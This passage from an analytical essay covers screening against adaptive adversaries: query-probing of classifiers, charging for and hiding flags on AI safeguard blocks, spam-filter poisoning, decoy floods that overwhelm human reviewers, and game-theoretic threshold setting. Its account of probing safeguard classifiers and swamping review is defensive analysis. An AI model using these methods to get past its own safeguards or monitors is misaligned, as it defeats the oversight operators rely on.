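Adaptive attackers have since exploited that threshold. Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that existing detectors do not yet provide security. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that attackers can adjust their changes so that no two queries are similar enough to set off the alarm, and that comparing queries in pairs can also flag honest users whose queries are alike.

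*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) looks for a second sign of probing, a pattern in the classifier's responses over time. The pattern arises because each query in a search depends on earlier answers, and it may remain even when the queries look different. An attacker could presumably disguise the pattern too, but might have to add queries that don't help the search.

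### Selecting at random

Random checks limit what a prober can learn. In the Carnival Booth example, a passenger who has flown unselected a hundred times still has a 2% chance of a random search on the next flight. But random checks leave fewer searches for people the profile flags. Replacing the profile entirely with random checks would lower the share of attackers caught from 56% to 29% if nobody probed, so the choice depends on how attackers are likely to react.

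The random choice must also come too late for anyone to act on it. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random*, an article on Statistics.com, discussed a warning that the bar code on a boarding pass revealed whether its holder would get a full or a limited check. A passenger who could read the code would know which check to expect before reaching the airport. The article suggested rolling dice at the checkpoint instead.

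Randomising a computer filter's answers near the boundary may only slow the search. Suppose the filter flags a borderline item 60% of the time, with a fresh random choice at each submission. Someone who submits it about 100 times has about a 98% chance of seeing a majority of flags. The operator could limit repeats, but would need a way to recognise them. Random answers also mean that the same honest message may pass one day and fail the next.

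### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic uses pricing to help defend the classifiers that screen every request to its Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. These classifiers may block a request before the model produces any output. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for such blocks "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards" when the request involves biology, distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities), or frontier language model development. It does not charge for requests blocked before output in other categories, such as offensive cybersecurity.

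Charging for each blocked request mainly affects people who have many requests blocked. If each block cost one cent, a prober who needed 10,000 blocks would pay $100, while an honest user who sent 1,000 requests and had 1% of them wrongly blocked would pay ten cents. A well-funded group could afford $100, so the charge is more likely to deter people who probe casually or on a very large scale.

Anthropic says the three categories are those with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. This sensibly limits the cost to honest users, although it leaves early blocks free in cybersecurity, where the company tells users to expect high fallback rates. But the lowest rates may not be low, and the page gives no figures. Anthropic also describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and does not recommend the models for professional biology research. It may regard blocking a vaccine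 researcher's virology question as intended, not as a false positive, but the researcher would pay for the block in either case.

The classifiers also screen files, search results and material from connected services, so a user may be blocked because of text that somebody else wrote.

### Hidden and visible flags

A notice that a classifier has flagged a request helps honest users understand what happened, but it also shows probers which requests the classifier flags. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, users whose requests it flagged for cybersecurity or biology could see that a less capable model had replied. Anthropic initially withheld such a notice for requests related to developing frontier language models. Fable 5 would still respond to these, but less effectively, and the system card specified that the intervention was "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic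 estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The estimate does not separate rivals trying to copy the model from researchers with legitimate projects.

The policy was public, on page 13 of a 319-page document, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. But users could not see whether it had weakened a particular answer. Critics quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* worried that academic researchers might test a weakened model without knowing it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers also objected to paying for a model that did not do what they expected.

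Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. In a follow-up article, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that software developers would receive a reason for each flag. The restriction remained. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

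Hiding the flag makes probing harder, because a weaker answer is harder to recognize than a refusal. A rival laboratory could still give the model problems with known solutions and measure how well it does. A researcher with one unsolved problem has nothing to compare the answer with, and may spend days looking for a mistake in the wrong place. Secrecy is therefore likely to mislead honest users more than the companies Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic had also accepted visible notices for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could cause catastrophic harm, so it is difficult to argue that this category needed more secrecy.

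If visible flags make the boundary easier to find, the operator may have to lower the threshold and flag more honest requests. But visible flags also help the operator find its mistakes. The day after the release, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw that the question had triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. If the flag had been hidden, the writer would have received a slightly worse explanation and had no reason to report it.

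## Attacks that exploit false positives and the people who review them

An adversary can also gain by making the screen flag so much that users switch it off or reviewers cannot keep up. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, classifies attacks that cause false positives as "availability" violations and attacks that cause false negatives, such as evasion, as "integrity" violations.

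### Poisoning a spam filter

Nelson and colleagues poisoned the training data of SpamBayes with attack messages full of ordinary words. The simulated victim correctly labelled these messages as spam, which raised the spam scores of those words. Legitimate messages that used the same words then looked like spam to the filter. The attacker needed no access to the victim's computer and did not have to mislabel anything.

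The filter in the main test learned from 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail (101 messages), the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Attack messages containing 98,568 dictionary words did less damage because they lacked slang and common misspellings.

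The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each message was very long. At 2% of the training mail, the Usenet messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. An operator who checked the length of messages as well as their number would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

The idea predates 2008. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), three researchers at Dalhousie University lowered a spam filter's precision in 2004 by adding common English words to spam. Nelson and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on Autograph, a system that writes rules to block computer worms. The attacker first behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to flag it, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic, which leads Autograph to write rules that block legitimate traffic.

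An attacker may want to block only one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 20 target messages and a mailbox of 5,000 messages. An attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words in the target changed the target's classification in 60% of cases. Twenty targets are too few for a precise estimate. This attack is probably harder to notice than the first one, because the filter still works normally on other mail.

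The first of two defences that Nelson and colleagues tried was to test each message before the filter learned from it. They trained a small filter with and without the message and compared its errors on 50 other messages. Adding any attack message full of dictionary words made the filter misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, while adding an ordinary spam message made it misclassify an average of at most 4.4 more. A cut-off between those two figures caught all the dictionary-word attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. The test did not work against the attack aimed at a single message, because that attack affects mail that has not yet arrived.

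The second defence reset the filter's thresholds to suit the new scores. The attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail. With the new thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail, and left users to sort it. The attack had made the two classes harder to separate, and changing the thresholds cannot undo that.

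Adversaries can also provoke the false positives of AI safeguards on purpose, so that an AI model denies service to somebody else.

### More flagged items than reviewers can examine

An adversary who cannot influence the training data can still flood reviewers with items that the classifier flags. In the million-item example, suppose that reviewers have time to examine 5,000 flagged items, choose them at random, and recognise every harmful item among them.

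| Threshold | Items flagged | Harmful items flagged | Harmful items found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158,737 | 98 | 3 |
| 2 | 22,832 | 84 | 18 |
| 2.58 | about 5,000 | 66 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 50 | 50 |

At a threshold of 2, the classifier flags 84 harmful items, but the reviewers can examine only 22% of everything it flags, so they find 18. At a threshold of 2.58, the classifier flags fewer harmful items, but the reviewers find many more of them because they can examine everything it flags. Raising the threshold further leaves reviewers idle. The best threshold is therefore the lowest one at which the reviewers can examine every flagged item, and it depends on how many reviewers there are. The Bayes rule ignores the limit on reviewers' time because it assumes that somebody acts on every flag.

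Suppose an adversary sends 20,000 decoys, harmless items built to score above 2.58. The classifier flags 25,000 items, the reviewers examine one in five, and they find 13 harmful items instead of 66. The adversary does not have to alter any harmful items. Sending decoys may also carry little risk, since they contain nothing harmful for the reviewers to find.

The operator must decide whether to pass or hold the 20,000 unreviewed items. Passing them lets through 53 harmful items that the reviewers would have caught. Holding them stops those items but delays honest senders. If the reviewers can examine 5,000 items a day, clearing the queue takes five days, and an adversary who only wanted to disrupt the service has succeeded.

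Reviewers can protect themselves to some extent by starting with the highest scores. Without decoys, this finds 66 harmful items even if the threshold is still at 2, because the 5,000 highest scores are the ones above 2.58. Against decoys, the result depends on how high they score:

| How reviewers choose 5,000 of the 25,000 flagged items | Found if decoys score just above 2.58 | Found if decoys score 5 |
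|---|---|---|
| At random | 13 | 13 |
| Highest scores first | 66 | 2 |
| Half by highest score, half at random from the rest | 58 | 9 |

Ranking defeats clumsy decoys completely, but against good ones it is worse than choosing at random. Good decoys may not be hard to make, because a decoy does not have to work as an attack and its maker can fill it with suspicious features. Monotone detectors offer no protection, because adding features to a decoy can never lower its score.

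Splitting the reviewers' time performs slightly worse against clumsy decoys but avoids the worst result against good ones. The operator could also group similar items and let reviewers dismiss a whole group at once, but an adversary could hide a harmful item in a group of decoys or make the decoys less alike.

### Reviewers who rarely see a threat

The analysis so far has assumed perfect reviewers. Real reviewers miss some harmful items, and they miss a larger share when harmful items are rare. At a threshold of 2.58, about 1.3% of the items in the queue are harmful, and the 20,000 decoys reduce that to 0.27%.

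In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. If the reviewers in the example missed 30%, they would find 46 of the 66 harmful items without a flood and 9 of the 13 with one.

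Professional training does not prevent the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new screeners, who also missed a larger share of threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did.

The cause is less certain. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often notice the rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. They gave 20 young adults a similar search for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer.

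| Displays with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct themselves, misses still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer in Fleck and Mitroff's study. The rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in each group, their conclusion that rarity has no effect on misses under these conditions is too strong. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found corrections helped only marginally when the search was difficult. Still, letting a screener call back the last bag takes little effort and would catch some of these errors.

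A later field study suggests that the effect matters in radiology too. Fleck and Mitroff had also doubted that it mattered much there, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with three to five seconds for a bag at an airport. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread these over nine months, which left the base rate almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that 12% of the cancers were missed in that session, compared with 30% in the clinic. A special session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

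Screeners are also more likely to miss a particular kind of threat if that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A smuggler who uses something screeners hardly ever see may therefore have an advantage, even if the screeners often find other illegal items.

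### A higher threshold or poorer sensitivity

A reviewer is also a classifier, who judges how suspicious an item looks and reports it if it passes a threshold. Misses can increase because the reviewer raises that threshold or because harmful and benign items become harder to tell apart, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. The reviewer's false positives help to distinguish the two, since a higher threshold reduces them and a loss of sensitivity alone does not.

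In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false positives fell as tools became rarer. The last two columns below, both in standard deviations, come from applying the two-bell-curve model to the average error rates of the people who could not make corrections.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False positive rate | Observers' threshold | Distance between the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 2.46 | 3.7 |
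| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 2.85 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.24 | 3.7 |

The distance between the means hardly changes, so on this model the whole increase in misses comes from the higher threshold. Averages over ten people are not conclusive, but they are consistent with a much larger body of evidence. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers' thresholds were higher when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations on a scale comparable across studies. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

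The true shift is probably smaller. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Few of the studies tested base rates below 1%, where most real screening happens.

Raising the threshold can be a reasonable response to a lower base rate. Under the Bayes rule, a fall from 50% to 2% would justify raising it by about 1.0 in this experiment, however the two errors are weighted, and the observers raised theirs by 0.8. But an airport wants a very low threshold because a missed bomb would do so much damage, while a screener who has seen thousands of harmless bags and no bombs may be more concerned about holding up the queue.

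Reviewers may also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. They may miss some threats because they never look at them, and a lower threshold for reporting would not help with those.

### Telling reviewers whether they were right

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where observers were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn not to expect a target.

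Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into categories. As one category became rarer, people who received no feedback put more borderline items into it, while those who received feedback put in fewer. In a face-matching task, the usual low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

Reviewing flagged messages or face-recognition alerts probably resembles these sorting tasks more than it resembles a hunt for a hidden tool. If reviewers learn the outcome of each case, a flood of decoys might therefore make them dismiss real threats. Without that feedback, it might make them judge more harmless items to be threats. These experiments are only a rough guide, because people who review automated flags know that a machine has already found the item suspicious. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided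 detection and AI cues among the other factors that influence the low-prevalence effect.

Attempts to lower reviewers' thresholds have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts of trials with feedback and many targets into a long series with no feedback and few targets. False positives also rose, as expected if the bursts lowered the threshold without improving sensitivity. A 2025 study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports two further remedies in its title. An employer might find it hard to keep giving reviewers false feedback for long.

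### Putting false threats in the queue

Many airports use a related remedy called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener should report it, and the system then shows whether the screener was right. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) gives three purposes for it: making threats seem less rare, giving screeners feedback, and measuring each screener's performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

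In the million-item example, if the operator puts 450 known harmful items in the queue, the reviewers have time for only 4,550 real items, which include 65 harmful ones instead of 66. About 10% of the items they see are now harmful. If their miss rate fell from 30% to 16%, as in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, they would find 55 of the real harmful items instead of 46. Their false positives would probably increase too.

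This works only if the reviewers mistake the false threats for real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. After adjusting for the number of missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images look realistic. But screeners who learn to spot the flaws may raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons. The airport's average detection rate of 88% on projected threats may overstate how many real threats its screeners would catch. Covert tests with real objects measure that more directly.

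There is little evidence that the method improves the detection of real threats. CREST's *What improves people’s ability to detect rare targets*, a guide to the research, warns that it may not yet be possible to make the images realistic enough to change screeners' sense of how common threats are. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each mammogram.

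American airports had used projected threats for years and might have supplied better evidence. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for Congress, found that airports' reports of the results were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had not done a national analysis of the results it did have.

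## Choosing a threshold when the adversary reacts to it

A strict screen may discourage people from sending harmful items, so the operator cannot measure the base rate first and then use it in the Bayes rule. The operator can instead choose a threshold that limits losses at any base rate, or try to predict how attackers will respond and set the threshold accordingly.

### A threshold for an unknown base rate

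The minimax rule chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss over all possible base rates. At a given threshold, the expected loss per item is

base rate × (cost of a false negative × false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × (cost of a false positive × false positive rate)

This is a weighted average of the two amounts in brackets, which are the expected losses from a harmful item and from a benign one. An average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the larger one is the worst case. Raising the threshold increases the loss from harmful items and reduces the loss from benign ones. The worst case is therefore smallest at the threshold where the two losses are equal.

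In the million-item example, where both kinds of error count equally, this happens at a threshold of 1.5. Both error rates are then 6.7%, so the overall error rate is 6.7% at every base rate. If harmful items are as rare as 100 in the million, a threshold of 1.5 gives about 66,800 errors, while the Bayes threshold of 4.57 gives 97.

The rule gives absurd results when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the two losses are equal at a threshold of about −0.78, where the classifier flags 78% of benign items. The Bayes rule would give the same threshold if about 8.5% of all items were harmful, which is 850 times the base rate in the example.

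Using the minimax rule amounts to assuming that an opponent sets the base rate to do the operator as much damage as possible. Real attackers want money, information or publicity, and they stay away if they expect to lose more than they gain. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, criticise earlier research as too pessimistic for treating the attacker's aims as the exact opposite of the defender's.

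### When an attack stops paying

Suppose an attacker gains g if the screen misses the item and loses p if the screen catches it. If the detection rate is D, the attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − D) × g − D × p

The payoff falls to zero when D = g / (g + p), and a rational attacker gives up at any higher detection rate. If the gain is four times the penalty (g = 4 and p = 1), attacking stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 80%. In the million-item example, a fifth of harmful items score more than 0.84 below their mean of 3, so a threshold of about 2.16 catches the other 80% and produces about 15,500 false positives. If the penalty is four times the gain, a detection rate of 20% is enough, so the threshold can rise to 3.84, which produces only about 61 false positives.

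This calculation uses neither the base rate nor the operator's costs. Both matter for whether the operator will keep the threshold there.

Suppose a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false positive and neither side can commit to a strategy first. If nobody attacked, every flag would be a false positive and the operator would want to raise the threshold, which would make attacking profitable again. If many people attacked, the operator would lower the threshold until attacking lost money. The two sides are in balance (a Nash equilibrium) only if attackers expect to break even and the operator has no reason to move the threshold.

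Attackers with g = 4 and p = 1 break even at a threshold of about 2.158. The Bayes rule gives that threshold only if the likelihood ratio there equals (1 − base rate) / (10,000 × base rate). That ratio is e^(3 × 2.158 − 4.5), or about 7.2, so this condition determines the base rate, which must be about one harmful item for every 72,000 benign ones.

| Gain compared with penalty | Detection rate needed | Threshold | False positives per million | Harmful items in equilibrium |
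|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 3.84 | 61 | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 3 | 1,350 | 1 in 900,000 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 2.16 | 15,500 | 1 in 72,000 |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 0.67 | 251,000 | 1 in 830 |

In this equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If each miss does the operator ten times as much harm, the threshold stays where it is and the share of attackers falls to a tenth of what it was. If the penalty for attackers rises, the threshold can rise too, so fewer honest people are flagged. When g = 4, raising the penalty from p = 1 to p = 4 cuts false positives from 15,500 to 1,350.

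The last row of the table shows why deterrence fails when the penalty is close to zero. To deter an attacker who stands to gain 100 times what they could lose, the operator must flag a quarter of all benign items. With no penalty, only perfect detection would work, because the attacker can keep trying without losing anything. Many online abusers face almost no penalty, since they lose only a throwaway account. Charging for blocked requests raises p, but a one-cent charge against an attack worth a dollar still leaves the attacker at the 100-to-1 ratio in the last row.

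### Announcing a threshold and keeping to it

At the equilibrium for g = 4 and p = 1, about 14 items in a million are harmful, and about three of those get through. The operator loses about 28,000 units from misses and 15,500 from false positives, a total of about 43,000. Suppose the operator could instead announce a threshold slightly below 2.16, which is almost the same as the equilibrium threshold, and convince attackers that it would stay there. None of them would attack, and the total loss would be 15,500.

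A threshold chosen to deter attackers can be hard to maintain. A screen that deters every attacker catches none, so its precision is zero and its operator sees thousands of false alarms a day. The operator is then strongly tempted to raise the threshold, and attackers who expect this will not be deterred. A published rule or a legal duty to screen may help by making it harder to raise the threshold quietly.

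Deterrence is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it causes. If only three people per million items would ever consider attacking, the operator would do slightly better to set the threshold at 2.67 and let them try, for a total loss of about 14,900 units.

The calculation is sensitive to the attackers' payoffs, which the operator can only guess. Suppose 100 people would consider attacking and their gain is actually five times the penalty. Deterring them takes a detection rate of about 83%. A threshold of 2.16 detects only 80% of attacks, so all 100 people attack and 20 get through, causing a loss of 200,000 units. An operator can allow for errors in the estimated payoffs by setting the threshold lower than the estimate requires. A threshold of 2 deters anyone whose gain is up to 5.3 times the penalty, but adds about 7,300 false positives.

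Some attackers will not respond to any penalty, because they misjudge the risk or don't care about it, but deterring the others is still worthwhile. If ten of the 100 potential attackers can't be deterred, a threshold of 2.16 keeps the other 90 away, and the operator loses about 35,500 units in total. If there are more than about 14 undeterrable attackers per million items, applying the Bayes rule to them alone gives a threshold below 2.16, which also deters everyone else.

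### Inspectors, treaties and train tickets

Researchers have studied such contests, called inspection games, since the 1960s, beginning with the verification of arms control treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats an inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate to hide a violation.

The simplest example, from *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), is a passenger who decides whether to pay the fare and a transport company that decides whether to check tickets. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the company €1.20. In equilibrium, the company checks one trip in 20, so a passenger without a ticket expects to pay €3 in fines, the same as the fare. One passenger in 50 has no ticket, so each check brings in €1.20 on average, the same as its cost. As in the deterrence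 game, the frequency of checks depends on the passenger's payoffs (the fare divided by the fine), and the frequency of cheating depends on the company's (the cost of a check divided by the fine).

In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors took in only about half of what they cost. Low income from fines does not by itself show that inspections are failing, because inspectors who checked everyone would collect no fines. Avenhaus found that the frequency of checks in Munich was close to the one he recommended based on his model. He suggested that the income fell short partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. The inspectors also took too little account of differences in how often and when passengers travel.

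An arms inspector may raise a false alarm, unlike a ticket inspector, who can see whether a ticket is valid. Avenhaus shows that false alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that keeps to the treaty also risks an accusation. To deter violations, violating the treaty must be worse for the state than complying and sometimes being accused. The effect is small in the million-item example. If a false positive harms an honest person half as much as the penalty harms an attacker, the detection rate needed for g = 4 and p = 1 rises only from 80% to 80.15%. The effect is larger when a screen flags many honest people and they are treated almost as harshly as offenders.

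The arms control model also shows that an inspector can secure compliance by committing to a false alarm rate in advance. If the inspector only decides whether to verify, at a fixed false alarm rate, there is no equilibrium in which the state always complies. Verifying a state known to comply would produce only false alarms, so the inspector would stop, and the state could then cheat safely. In a version that Avenhaus calls "inspector leadership", the inspector always verifies and credibly announces the false alarm rate beforehand. The inspector chooses the lowest rate at which the state does not gain by cheating, and the state complies.

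Diplomats have objected that such models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance to be in a state's interest requires working out what the state would gain by cheating. The objection that the payoffs are unknown is harder to answer. In the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), the economist Akira Okada distinguishes between detection and deterrence. A plan to detect a violation as early as possible, assuming one will occur, depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. A plan to deter violations also depends on what he calls political parameters, which describe how much each side values each outcome.

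### Detectors that help the attacker

Companies that buy fraud or intrusion detectors also have to choose between decision theory, which assumes that the detector's settings do not influence attackers, and game theory, which assumes that they do. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared the two methods. An earlier version of the work, *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003), found that game theory usually led to lower costs, because decision theory often made the detector too strict or too lenient. But decision theory did as well or better when the two methods gave similar settings.

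All of these results can occur in the million-item example. Suppose again that 100 potential attackers have g = 4 and p = 1, and that a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false positive. The game without commitment costs the operator about 43,000 units. The table gives the cost to an operator who applies the Bayes rule to a fixed estimate of the base rate.

| Estimated base rate | Threshold | Who attacks | Total cost |
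|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | Nobody | 66,800 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2.04 | Nobody | 20,900 |
| 1 in a million | 3.04 | All 100 | 515,000 |

An operator who never revises their estimate of the attack rate keeps the threshold in place even when nobody attacks, which has the same effect as a commitment. With an estimate between about 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 72,000, the operator does better than in the game without commitment. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 makes the threshold stricter than deterrence requires, while an estimate of 1 in a million makes it so lenient that everyone attacks.

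Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that the payoffs needed for game theory are hard to estimate and that the probability of an attack is easier to obtain. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, a later article in the same journal, argues that decision analysis can often handle strategic opponents as well as game theory can. The two positions are compatible if the decision analyst accounts for the attacker's likely response. The harmful mistake in the table is treating the base rate as constant.

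A detector can leave a firm worse off than having none. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) found that an intrusion detector has a positive value only if its detection rate exceeds a critical level, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. Below that level, the detector encourages hackers.

A small example shows how this can happen. A firm has 1,000 users, any of whom might attack it, with g = 4 and p = 1 as before. An attack does 150 units of damage. Investigating a user costs one unit and reveals any attack, which lets the firm recover 100 of the 150 units. An investigation is therefore worthwhile only if the user has at least a 1% chance of being an attacker.

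Without a detector, the firm investigates 80% of users at random, and 1% of users attack. The firm then installs a detector with the threshold at 3, which flags half of the attackers and hardly any honest users. Investigating everyone flagged catches only 50% of attackers, so to catch 80% as before, the firm must also investigate 60% of the remaining users. It will do that only if 1% of the unflagged users are attackers. Because the detector flags half of the attackers, about 2% of all users attack at equilibrium.

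| Detector | Attackers flagged | Users who attack | Firm's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1 in 100 | 1,500 |
| Threshold of 3 | 50% | 1 in 51 | 1,990 |
| Threshold of 2 | 84% | 1 in 3,700 | 41 |

The weak detector doubles the number of attacks because the firm becomes less willing to check people the detector has not flagged. With the threshold at 2, the detector flags more than the necessary 80% of attackers, so the firm can ignore everyone else and attacks become rare. Most of the benefit comes from deterrence, as Cavusoglu and colleagues also concluded. They also show that having a detector never leaves a firm worse off if it chooses the best setting for its circumstances.

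These models assume that both sides calculate correctly. *A game-theory approach to configuration of detection software with decision errors* (Gao, Zhong and Mei, 2013) extends the analysis to firms and users who may not act as they intended.

### Why defenders randomise

So far the attacker has decided only whether to attack, but attackers can usually choose how much to attempt as well. A fixed threshold then sets how much they can attempt without being flagged. If the operator flags every transfer above $10,000, thieves will move $9,999. If the operator lowers the limit to catch them, they will adjust again, as the spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated contest.

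Dritsoula and colleagues analyse a game in which the attacker picks one of many possible attacks and the defender picks any rule for flagging behaviour. The attacker keeps each attack's reward even if the defender detects it, but detection carries a fixed penalty. An example is a malicious app that earns money until the app store removes it. Honest users behave at random and sometimes do the same things as attackers.

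A rule can flag any combination of behaviours, so the number of possible rules is very large. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by using only rules that flag every behaviour worth more than a certain amount to an attacker. In most cases, the defender should choose at random among several such thresholds. Except for the lowest and highest thresholds in the mix, the probability of using each one is the difference between the attacker's reward at that level and at the next level down, divided by the attacker's penalty for being detected.

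Suppose a malicious app can collect personal data at four levels, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 units to its maker, and the maker loses 2.5 units if the store removes the app. There are 1,000 honest apps for each malicious one, and the store loses 0.01 units for each false positive. In equilibrium, the store flags levels 3 and 4 40% of the time, only level 4 another 40% of the time, and nothing the remaining 20%.

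| Level of data collection | Honest apps | Chance of a flag | Maker's expected payoff | Malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 40% | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 5% | 80% | 2 | 20% |

The makers expect the same payoff from levels 2, 3 and 4, so learning the probabilities gives them no advantage. Malicious apps are split between levels 3 and 4 in the same ratio as honest ones, three to one. If they were more concentrated at either level, the store would always flag apps at that level. Dritsoula and colleagues describe this as imitating normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding attacks.

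The store's total loss, including the maker's gain, is 3 units per malicious app. If the store always flagged only level 4, makers would choose level 3 and the loss would be 3.5. If it always flagged levels 3 and 4, makers would choose level 2, but the additional false positives would bring the loss to 4.

Dritsoula and colleagues discuss the limits of their model. It does not fit spam filtering, because a spammer gains nothing from a message that the recipient never sees. It assumes that both sides know all the payoffs and that there is only one type of attacker. It also fixes the share of attackers, so screening cannot deter anyone from attacking. The deterrence game, by contrast, lets people choose whether to attack but not how.

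### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

The same reasoning applies when the defender chooses where to look. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California that creates random schedules for police checkpoints on the approach roads and dog patrols in the terminals. It assumes that the police commit to a strategy first and that attackers watch the patrols before they act.

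Suppose one dog team covers two terminals. An attack is worth 2 to the attacker at the larger terminal and 1 at the smaller one, and fails wherever the dogs are. If the team always guards the larger terminal, the attacker goes to the smaller one and gains 1. If the team tosses a coin each day, the attacker chooses the larger terminal and gains 1 on average. The best schedule sends the dogs to the larger terminal on two days in three, chosen at random, which limits the attacker's average gain to two-thirds at either terminal. An attacker who watches for months will learn these odds but still won't know where the dogs will be the next day.

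The schedule depends on accurate estimates of how much an attacker values each target. Its success is also hard to measure, because there is no record of the attacks it deters.

### Selecting people by the square root of their risk

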